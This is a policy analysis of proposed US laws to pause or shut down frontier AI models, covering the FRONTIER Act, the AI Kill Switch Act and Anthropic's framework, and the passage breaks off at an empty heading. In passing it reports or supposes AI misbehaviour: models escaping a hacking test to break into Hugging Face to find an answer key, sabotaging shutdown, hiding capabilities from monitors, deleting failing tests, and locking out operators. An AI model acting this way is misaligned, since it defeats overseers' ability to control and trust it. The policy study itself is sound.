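An informal request has advantages over an order. Officials did not have to draft legal findings before OpenAI changed its launch plans. No existing customer lost a service, whereas Anthropic's users lost two models overnight. The government could expand the list of partners as testing continued and end the restriction without a formal proceeding. Secrecy also has a purpose, because a detailed public finding might reveal unfixed software flaws. Models also improve so quickly that rules written in June could soon be out of date.

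De Mooy accepts that security review before release is reasonable, but she denies that it requires this much secrecy. For decades, the government has published simple thresholds in its export rules, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review and keeping the tests secret. They could also publish how many models they reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Instead, the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models.

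The other danger is favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delaying a company while approving a competitor in which the President's family has invested. The James Madison Institute, writing before the order, warned that a government able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions that begin as sensible conditions and later restrict speech. No public evidence shows that officials did any of this with GPT-5.6, but outsiders could not detect it if they had, because the names of the approved customers and the reasons for choosing them are secret.

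De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. The developer could appeal that decision to a different government authority. The main risk is that a dangerous model might be released before testers have finished. Officials could prevent that by issuing an order, but the only power they have used for this so far is export control, and it is legally doubtful whether that applies to hosted models.

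## The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

When federal officials decided to stop Fable 5 in June 2026, they had no law designed for this, so they used export controls. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, left open whether the order was wise but objected that the government had improvised with legally doubtful powers and given Anthropic no due process. He wanted Congress to write a proper framework. On July 23, three House Republicans and three House Democrats introduced a bill that contains one, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would also forbid any other federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on that ground by other means.

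The bill, H.R. 9925, grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft by Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.), according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Bullock had complained that the draft did not make clear what would happen if an outside auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate. Section 8 of the bill specifies what would happen, but only in the most urgent cases.

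### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

Section 8 covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including later fine-tuning. It applies to the company that trained the model, whatever its size or revenue. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold, and officials would again have to rely on laws written for other purposes.

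A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident of a certain size. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
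- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form somewhere "other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a general-purpose model. So a developer could not use this exclusion by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answers, which was Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5. The developer might still argue that help available from any cheap model is "publicly available", so that the first item on the list does not apply. Congress should settle this point, because nearly every paused developer will compare its model with competitors' models.

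The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Critics can attack this phrase from both sides. In ordinary speech, "imminent" means about to happen, and an official who reads the bill that way may act too late. For example, an outside assessor might find that a developer's security is too weak to keep thieves from copying a model's weights. The bill would require the largest developers to reply in writing within 14 days but not to make the recommended repairs, though later regulations might. If the Secretary waits until a theft is under way, an order will probably achieve nothing.

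The definition can also support a much looser reading, in which the catastrophic risk must be "present" but the harm need not be. A model that could help someone build a weapon two years from now arguably presents a catastrophic risk today. The bill sets no minimum probability, and a judge who asks only whether the Secretary was reasonable might accept this argument.

Supporters could fairly argue that the power is useful because its flexible standard lets the Secretary act early, while the high casualty and damage figures rule out trivial cases. But the standard does little to prevent misuse, since officials can imagine a billion-dollar cyberattack from almost any capable model. The surface-mining law in *Hodel* has a better test, under which a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone can correct it. Congress could define an imminent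 AI risk in the same way.

### The provisional order

Every case would begin with a provisional order. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists to issue one, and does not have to test the model first. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The bill sets no minimum time for this, so an hour might be enough. If the danger is too urgent, the Secretary can skip these steps, but must explain why in writing when serving the order and then promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

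The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must name the model, describe what creates the risk, give the preliminary basis for the order and set out the conditions for lifting it. It must also describe any corrective action the developer could take to remove the danger. These requirements would have made a large difference in June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that contained no explanation. They are stricter than the rules for a clinical hold, under which a drug company may have to wait 30 days for written reasons.

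The Secretary can stop all or part of a model's training, release to customers or use inside the company. An order can apply only to certain users, uses or means of access, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could block a model's cybersecurity functions without affecting a hospital's access. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions the storage of a model, but the provision authorizing orders does not. An order could therefore forbid the developer to run a badly secured model, but it is doubtful that it could require better security for a copy that nobody is using.

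Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model that relies substantially on its outputs or weights for training. This prevents a developer from making a small change and relaunching the model under a new name. But developers commonly use one model's outputs to train the next, so pausing one model could also delay its successor, even if the successor lacked the dangerous ability.

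An emergency order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps them break it, but not an unrelated person who downloaded the weights before the order was issued. The Secretary could perhaps issue separate orders against people who fine-tune such a copy, since they might count as developers themselves, but not against people who only run it.

### Deadlines and renewals

The table shows the longest that each step could take if the developer asks for a hearing on the last permitted day.

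| Step | Time limit | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| Developer receives the provisional order | Takes effect at once | 0 |
| Secretary sends the order to Congress | 3 days from issue | 3 |
| Developer asks for a hearing | 10 days from receipt | 10 |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days from the request | 40 |
| Provisional order lapses | 45 days from receipt, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is sooner | 45 |
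| Final order lapses | 90 days from issue | 135 |
| First renewal lapses | Up to 90 days | 225 |

The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and only after deciding any request for a hearing. If the Secretary has not decided by day 45, the provisional order lapses and no final order can follow. The Secretary cannot then issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. Missing the deadline therefore ends the restriction, whereas a clinical hold stays in place however late the FDA replies.

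A developer can shorten the process by requesting a hearing early. If it does so on day 2, the Secretary must decide by day 32, and the provisional order can last at most seven days after the decision.

A final order requires a full written finding that states its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a Secretary who publishes none never has to produce the assessment. This gives the Secretary a reason not to publish, when Congress should want to encourage publication. Congress could fix this simply by requiring the Secretary to publish methods within a year and to produce a technical assessment for every final order.

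The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, by making a new finding on the current facts. The developer does not get a new hearing. A model could therefore stay offline for years after one hearing, although the developer could challenge each renewal in court.

The developer can also ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift it, in whole or in part, once the developer meets the stated conditions or the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. Stated conditions would have helped Anthropic, which had no way of knowing what would satisfy Lutnick. They would also make it harder for officials to demand unrelated favours in exchange for lifting a pause, because the conditions would have to appear in the order from the start. However, the bill does not expressly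 limit those conditions to the hazard, and a developer could still offer more in private talks.

### The hearing and the courts

At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied" and carries the burden of proof. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this as a burden of "justifying the order", but the bill requires only that the Secretary show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase, which sounds easier to satisfy than proof that the danger probably exists. The Secretary also decides the case, though a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary may hear it first. An official who has just declared a catastrophic risk in writing may be reluctant to admit a mistake a month later.

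The duty to share information has no exception for classified material. Read literally, it would give developers more access to evidence than the *Ralls* ruling gave foreign investors, who see only unclassified evidence. Government lawyers would probably argue that the ordinary rules on classified information still apply. Officials might also leave intelligence out of their stated reasons to avoid disclosing it, which would make the order easier to challenge. A provision letting lawyers or experts with security clearances review the classified material would solve much of this problem.

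No court may review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. After that, the developer can sue in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., which can examine both orders. The court must set a schedule within 10 days and move as fast as possible, but has no deadline to rule. The losing side has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

These rules leave a serious gap in judicial review. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse or lifts it early, there is no final order, so no court can rule on whether the provisional one was justified. An official who wanted to spoil a competitor's product launch could take a model offline for up to 45 days and then drop the matter. The June order lasted 18 days, and a provisional order of that length would not have received ordinary review either. The developer would still get a hearing and Congress would still get a copy of the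 order, but neither can compensate the company or establish that the Secretary broke the law. Congress could close the gap by letting courts review expired provisional orders, as the *Ralls* court did with CFIUS's short-lived August order.

As an exception, a developer can immediately bring a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. The exception does not clearly cover a challenge to a particular order, such as a claim that the Secretary issued it to punish the company for its political views. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so a judge might hear such a challenge anyway, but the developer could spend much of the 45 days arguing over whether the judge may hear it.

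A judge reviews a final order under the standard "arbitrary and capricious" test. The bill makes temporary relief harder to get than the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) does, because even a stay requires the court to determine that the order is unlawful. A judge with serious doubts but no firm conclusion would have to leave the model offline.

### Penalties and publicity

Each violation of an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. Ignoring a provisional order for its full 45 days could cost $450 million. A leading developer might earn more than that from a popular model, so the other sanctions are important. The Attorney General could ask the court for an injunction without showing irreparable harm. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or arranged for someone else to do so, would face up to ten years in prison and a $1 million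 fine.

The Secretary must send every order to four congressional committees within three days, along with any explanation for acting without notice, and must report twice a year on how the Commerce Department has used the power. The Secretary must also publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions for trade secrets and security. The Secretary does not have to publish provisional orders, so customers might lose access to a model for six weeks without an official explanation, though the committees could press for one.

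### How a warning reaches the Secretary

The Secretary can act on information from anyone, including a competitor. The bill also creates two formal channels for warnings, and the main channel for imminent dangers covers very few companies. The table shows how duties increase with a developer's size, which the bill measures over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Duties that could reveal a danger |
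|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Also regular summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and an annual audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation |

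Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The term covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model's deception of its developer to defeat monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

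These reports describe things that have already gone wrong, so a developer that discovers a dangerous new ability in testing has no incident to report. A developer that learns of a way around its safeguards, as Anthropic did from Amazon, probably has none to report either if nobody has yet used it to cause harm. The reports go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must review them but has no express duty to pass an urgent one to the Secretary.

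The second channel is better suited to emergencies. A very large developer must hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that the Commerce Department licenses. If the assessor finds that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must then consider an emergency order but does not have to issue one or explain a refusal.

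The developer chooses and hires its assessor, which might make the assessor slow to report a client. To counter this, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke the assessor's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. The assessor is also immune from most lawsuits, so it need not fear being sued by the developer over a mistaken warning related to a catastrophe. Setting up this reporting channel might take well over a year, because the Commerce Department would first have to write the licensing rules and approve an assessor. The Secretary's emergency power would apply immediately.

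A company counts as very large only if it meets both financial tests. A laboratory that had raised $20 billion and spent it all on training, but had not yet sold anything, would fall into the lowest group. It would need no assessor and no annual audit, even if its model were the most capable in the world. A developer that gives its weights away and earns almost nothing would also fall into this group, unless its affiliates had large revenues, which the bill also counts. Section 8 would let the Secretary shut down such a company's model, but the government might not know it had a reason to.

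The bill gives officials no power to subpoena documents from a developer in that position. Employees could use a confidential channel that the July bill opens to the public, but the bill does not protect them from being fired for doing so. It drops the earlier draft's whistleblower protections, which Bullock had already criticised as too weak because they covered only people who reported a violation of federal law. The simplest improvement would be to extend the duty to hire an assessor to any developer above the spending threshold, whatever its revenue.

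### Would the exclusivity clause have stopped the June order?

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" for any part of the federal government to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other statute could authorise such a limit unless it expressly referred to section 8. Any action that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask the federal trial court in Washington to block it.

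The clause might not have stopped Lutnick. His June letter restricted Anthropic's models, but the clause applies only if he acted, at least in substantial part, because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The legal grounds he cited concerned foreign military-intelligence services and emerging technology. Government lawyers could argue that these are ordinary export-control concerns, that nobody had predicted 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and that section 8 therefore did not apply.

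Anthropic would have had a decent reply. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had publicly described the problem as help that amounted to a working cyberweapon, which sounds much like the first item in the bill's definition. A judge would not have to accept the letter's label, and mixed motives would be enough. But Anthropic would have needed evidence that officials feared harm on the scale the bill requires, and Lutnick never published his reasons. The outcome would probably have depended on emails and testimony that take months to obtain.

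The clause therefore gives officials an incentive to claim a smaller danger. An official who writes that a model could soon cause a catastrophe must follow section 8, with its hearing and 45-day limit, but one who writes that the same model raises "national-security concerns" can still try export controls, which have no time limit and very little court review. Congress could remove this incentive by making the clause cover any order that limits a frontier model because of what the model can do. A narrower fix would require written reasons for every such order, so that a court could at least compare them with the evidence.

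The Export Control Reform Act exempts export orders from ordinary review under the APA, but even as written, section 8 would let a developer sue over a disguised emergency order. The developer could sue the same day, whereas one that received a proper provisional order would have to wait. Only the targeted developer could sue, so section 8 would not help an affected customer such as Legion LegalTech.

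The clause may also cover informal pressure, because it applies to "any action" whose purpose or effect is to limit a model. The White House's request that OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6 had that effect. Officials would answer that a request is not this kind of action, or that they were worried about a risk short of catastrophe. Declaring a request "unenforceable" would change little, since OpenAI was legally free to refuse it. A court order against further requests would do more, but a developer would have to be willing to sue the government.

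The Secretary of Commerce's exclusive authority could cause problems in an emergency. If a model were attacking hospital networks, the FBI might want to seize the computers running it, and a developer could argue that only the Secretary may order that. The government could reply that a criminal investigation has a separate legal basis, and that the Secretary can issue a provisional order within hours. Both replies are reasonable, but nobody should have to settle the question during an attack. An express exception for criminal investigations and for defending government networks would place little burden on developers.

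The clause binds only the federal government. Section 9 would separately stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risks. It does not mention emergency shutdowns, so a state could apparently still create its own power to pause a model.

### The Secretary's dependence and the missing budget

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Under Secretary for AI Security would write the rules, license the assessors and read the incident reports. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, which the department's other under secretaries need. Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. The Secretary could therefore punish a company without any independent official's agreement, or ignore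 every warning to protect a favoured one.

Discussing the earlier draft, Bullock also worried that Lutnick, who had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety, might not treat the work as a priority. Lutnick signed the June order within days of a warning, so he is clearly willing to act against a model, but that doesn't show he would build a careful testing office.

Lack of funding is the more immediate problem. The earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing testing body, and put it in charge of the system. The July bill authorises no money for the new office. The office can charge large developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. An office without technical staff would struggle to tell a real danger from a competitor's exaggeration within 45 days, and the Secretary would have to rely on whoever supplied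 the warning.

Defenders of the bill can point out that Congress often creates a programme in one law and funds it in another. They can also argue that one accountable Cabinet member will act faster than a commission, and that the President could dismiss a Secretary who abused the power. The second argument is a good one for letting the Secretary issue the provisional order, but it is much weaker for the hearing a month later, when there is time to involve someone else. Congress could give the hearing to a judge or a panel outside the Commerce Department without slowing the first order.

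Bullock thought an imperfect federal system could still be worth creating, because expertise takes years to build and a later administration might use it well. His point applies to the rules on audits and reporting, but less well to a power to shut down products, because that power can do damage before the government has built that expertise.

### Whether a suspension is a prior restraint

Developers would probably also challenge section 8 under the First Amendment as a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts rarely allow such orders. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. A suspended developer would argue that the Secretary had blocked all of its model's output, including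 harmless answers about taxes or history.

The developer's procedural argument would rely on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland made cinemas submit films to a board of censors before showing them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof, that any restraint before a court ruled had to be brief, and that the court had to decide promptly. The censor also had to go to court or let the film be shown. Section 8 puts the burden on the Secretary at the hearing but does not meet most of the other requirements. The developer must start the lawsuit, has to wait up to 45 days to do so, and is not guaranteed a ruling by any date. If *Freedman* applied, the provisional order would be hard to defend.

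The government's best answer is that *Freedman* concerns censorship of what people say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city did not need these safeguards for park permits unrelated to the content of anyone's speech. Officials would likewise describe section 8 as a rule about what a dangerous machine does.

That answer is convincing for only some of the hazards in the bill. A model that breaks into computers by itself, or escapes its developer's control, is doing something that the government could forbid a person to do. But a model usually helps with a weapon by providing information, so an order on that ground depends on what the model tells its users. Even then the government might win. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case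 after similar details appeared elsewhere, so the case settled little.

An order against publishing weights would raise the slightly different issue of prior restraint. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California found that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew the ruling when it agreed to rehear the case and never issued a replacement. Weights are much less readable than source code, which weakens the comparison, though researchers do study and exchange them.

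An order that blocked only a model's help with weapons would be far easier to defend than one that suspended the whole model. Section 8 permits narrow orders but does not expressly require them. It does require the Secretary to lift any part of an order that is not needed to prevent the risk, and a court could read that as a duty to keep the order narrow from the start. Writing that duty into the rules for provisional orders would help both the developer and the government's lawyers.

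### Where the bill stands

The House referred H.R. 9925 to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee the day the bill was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Later that month, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor.

The bipartisan partnership behind the July bill has since weakened. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though the two are still talking, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The July bill would have overridden parts of the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Obernolte had long wanted federal law to take precedence. The revision would no longer override stronger state laws. Like the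 original, it would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The closest Senate proposal is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced in the week of December 4. It goes much further and would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government testers inside AI companies and let the Secretary of Commerce block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Its emergency halting power would start almost immediately, but most of its provisions would take 18 months to come into force.

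H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help Trahan's version. It would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and its exclusivity clause would limit the President's own power.

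## The AI Kill Switch Act and the proposals of Anthropic and OpenAI

On the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Reps. Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced a shorter bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or shut down an AI model, but only after an incident. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lieu (2026) wrote in *AI is already too powerful* that the models were looking for the test's answer key.

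Anthropic and OpenAI had both published plans for federal oversight in June. They disagreed on whether the government should be able to block a model.

### What counts as an incident

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

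- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

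Only the second requires any harm. This is sensible up to a point, because a model that harmlessly resists a shutdown order today may resist one next month in a power station, where the consequences could be serious. But the definition of loss of control is very wide. It arguably covers a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, since the assistant is pursuing an unintended goal. Officials could probably find such an incident at any large developer, and so could choose which developer to act against.

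In other ways the trigger is too narrow. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the bill's text, a warning of such harm is not enough to use that power. When Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June, nobody was known to have used the method to hurt anyone, and the model had done what its users asked. Homeland Security would probably have had no incident to act on. If a terrorist were using a model to plan an attack, the department might not be able to act until people had died.

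The bill may not cover the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. Government lawyers could answer that the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as work in a "controlled environment", which the models had left. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define. The text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, so he probably settled the wording before the breach became public.

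Some exclusion for testing is necessary, because developers would have a reason not to look for bad behaviour if provoking it in a laboratory could get a product shut down. Congress could keep the exclusion but end it when a model reaches anyone else's computers.

The bill covers AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud-computing prices. The company must offer the system through a hosted service or something similar, so a company that only posts weights for download probably falls outside the bill. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this revenue condition could exempt every new model, since a model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025. A court might read the phrase as covering a company's AI products together. Homeland Security could also settle the point,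 because the bill requires it to update these definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that.

### From slowing a model to shutting it down

Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut down the whole system. They would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, which is slow for an emergency law. The FRONTIER Act allows only 72 hours.

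When it writes the rules, the department must consider requiring a wider set of graduated measures. For example, a company might limit a model's speed or computing power, disable one capability, or switch a hospital that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill requires the Secretary only to consider the graduated measures, so the Secretary could order a shutdown first. That is weaker than Lieu's description of the design as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The limit on an order is that it must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A court could enforce that requirement, and a company whose model had hidden a log file once would have a good argument against losing its whole product.

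An emergency order under the bill may require a company to suspend users whom the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. Suspending one dangerous user does far less damage than a shutdown. But after any covered incident, however minor, an official could also try to use this power against a critic or a political organisation. The bill gives suspended users no appeal of their own.

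After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and usage records, tell users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance, by inspection if necessary. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. Either penalty requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing first.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, told Roll Call that no law now guarantees that developers can shut down a system that slips out of control (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* dismisses the idea as science fiction, and opens with a model that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. That scenario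 exposes a gap in the bill, which requires a switch but does not expressly require one that the model cannot reach. The department would have 180 days to publish standards for shutting models down, but they would be voluntary.

### An appeal to the official who issued the order

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

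The Kill Switch Act offers better access to court than the FRONTIER Act, under which a developer might wait up to 45 days before an ordinary challenge. It does not require the company to wait or to ask the Secretary first. Because silence counts as refusal, officials cannot delay a lawsuit by not answering the petition, but the Secretary can also reject a detailed technical rebuttal without reading it. The bill does not require the order to include reasons. The Secretary must report the reasons to Congress, but has no deadline and no duty to send the company a copy, so the judges might begin with almost nothing to review.

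The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. An order would last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court struck it down, whereas a final order under the FRONTIER Act lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The Secretary would have the same leverage that Lutnick had over Anthropic in June.

Lieu calls the June order a "blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". His bill has no clause making the new power exclusive, however, so an official who found the new procedure inconvenient could use export controls instead.

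### How aviation separates the order from the review

The deadlines of 48 hours and five days also appear in aviation law. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificates that pilots, airlines and aircraft makers need. *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (U.S. Code, 2020) normally requires the FAA to explain its reasons and hear the holder first, and an appeal puts the order on hold. In an emergency, the FAA can skip the hearing and make the order effective immediately.

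The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The Board must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the order is on hold until the appeal ends. Before Congress added this step in 2000, a certificate holder could do little about an emergency order except wait up to 60 days for the Board's final decision.

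Suppose Homeland Security orders a model offline on March 1, 2027, and the developer uses all the time it has. The table compares the bill with a version of the aviation rules adapted to AI.

| Date | AI Kill Switch Act | Aviation rules |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Model goes offline | Model goes offline |
| March 3 | Last day to petition the Secretary | Last day to petition the separate board |
| March 8 | Secretary answers, or silence counts as refusal | Board rules on the emergency; if there is none, the model returns |
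| April 30 | Last day to petition the D.C. Circuit | |
| May 2 | | Board must decide the whole appeal |
| Afterwards | Order has no end date | Developer can take the Board's decision to court |

The separate board has no earlier decision of its own to defend. It also decides whether the order can wait for a full hearing, which is a narrower question than the Secretary would consider and one an outsider can answer within days.

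The review is less demanding than it looks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Petition for review of Administrator's determination of emergency*, a single NTSB judge rules on written filings, without a hearing, and assumes that the FAA's factual allegations are true. The judge decides whether, on those facts, delaying the order would likely harm safety. The holder may submit evidence about the urgency but cannot appeal the judge's ruling on it.

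Pilots' and operators' groups have fought this assumption for years. NBAA (2012), the business aviation association, reported that the NTSB declined to make substantial changes in November 2012. A month later, NBAA (2012) called the assumption unfair. The criticism has force, since a pilot who thinks the FAA has its facts wrong cannot prove it in the quick review. But a judge could hardly settle a dispute over a crash or a forged logbook in five days, and the full appeal, in which the Board does not have to accept the FAA's version of events, follows within 60 days.

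Even this modest review would have mattered in June. A judge could have assumed that officials were right about how Amazon's bypass worked and still considered Anthropic's evidence that much weaker models could do the same tasks. If that evidence held up, keeping Fable 5 offline for another month would have done almost nothing to protect people.

A separate reviewer also leaves a record of how the agency behaves, including criticism that an agency reviewing its own orders would be unlikely to publish. According to *Acting unethically?* by AOPA, the country's main association of private pilots, opinions by NTSB judges indicate that the FAA too often lets investigations run for months or years. The association says the agency then seeks emergency revocation to get around a rule against stale complaints.

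The Board's independence has limits. In *Pham v. NTSB*, the D.C. Circuit held that the Board must accept the FAA's choice of penalty unless the penalty is "unwarranted in law or is without justification in fact", AOPA reported in *For the record FAA vs NTSB*. An AI law that copied this structure would need to say whether the reviewer can replace a shutdown with a milder restriction. It would also need a reviewer, and no body comparable to the NTSB exists for AI. The NTSB had decades of experience with aircraft before Congress gave it this task. CAISI has the technical staff and is outside Homeland Security, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose Secretary would already have advised on the order.

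### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's chief executive also used aviation as a model. On June 10, two days before the Commerce Department's order, Amodei (2026) argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models, like aircraft, should undergo mandatory testing, and that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

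Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the framework would therefore cover a laboratory that spends this much but has not yet sold anything.

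Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would get the unredacted report and access to the most capable models, and would publish its own assessment.

A government agency could seek a remedy in four situations:

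- the developer's reports or the outside evaluation are missing;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe in one of the four areas, even with safeguards working.

The possible remedies are fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem and, "in extreme cases", limits on models already in use.

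Anthropic's suggested safeguards against misuse are more developed than those in the Kill Switch Act. The agency could act only on one of the four grounds, not on its own view of the risk. It would have to hold models of equivalent capability to the same standard. It might also have to sue for any remedy. In an emergency, it could issue an order without suing first, but the order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

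These rules would have helped Anthropic a great deal in the June dispute. Officials would have needed a finding from one of the required assessments, not just a tip from Amazon, and would have had to compare Fable 5 with similar models. The assessment requirement could be dangerous in a real emergency. If an intelligence agency learned that a model was helping to build a weapon, officials could not seek a remedy until a risk assessment had confirmed it.

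Amodei's call for a power to block models is also firmer than Anthropic's framework. Anthropic presents the blocking power as a range of options that lawmakers can combine, and suggests they could start with a lighter version. It does not specify which agency would act, what counts as a "significant" risk or an extreme case, or how long an emergency order could last before a court ruled. The outside evaluator reviews a developer's latest risk report, so a new model could apparently go on sale months before anyone independent examined it. This is much looser than aircraft certification, which is required before a plane carries passengers.

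### OpenAI's blueprint

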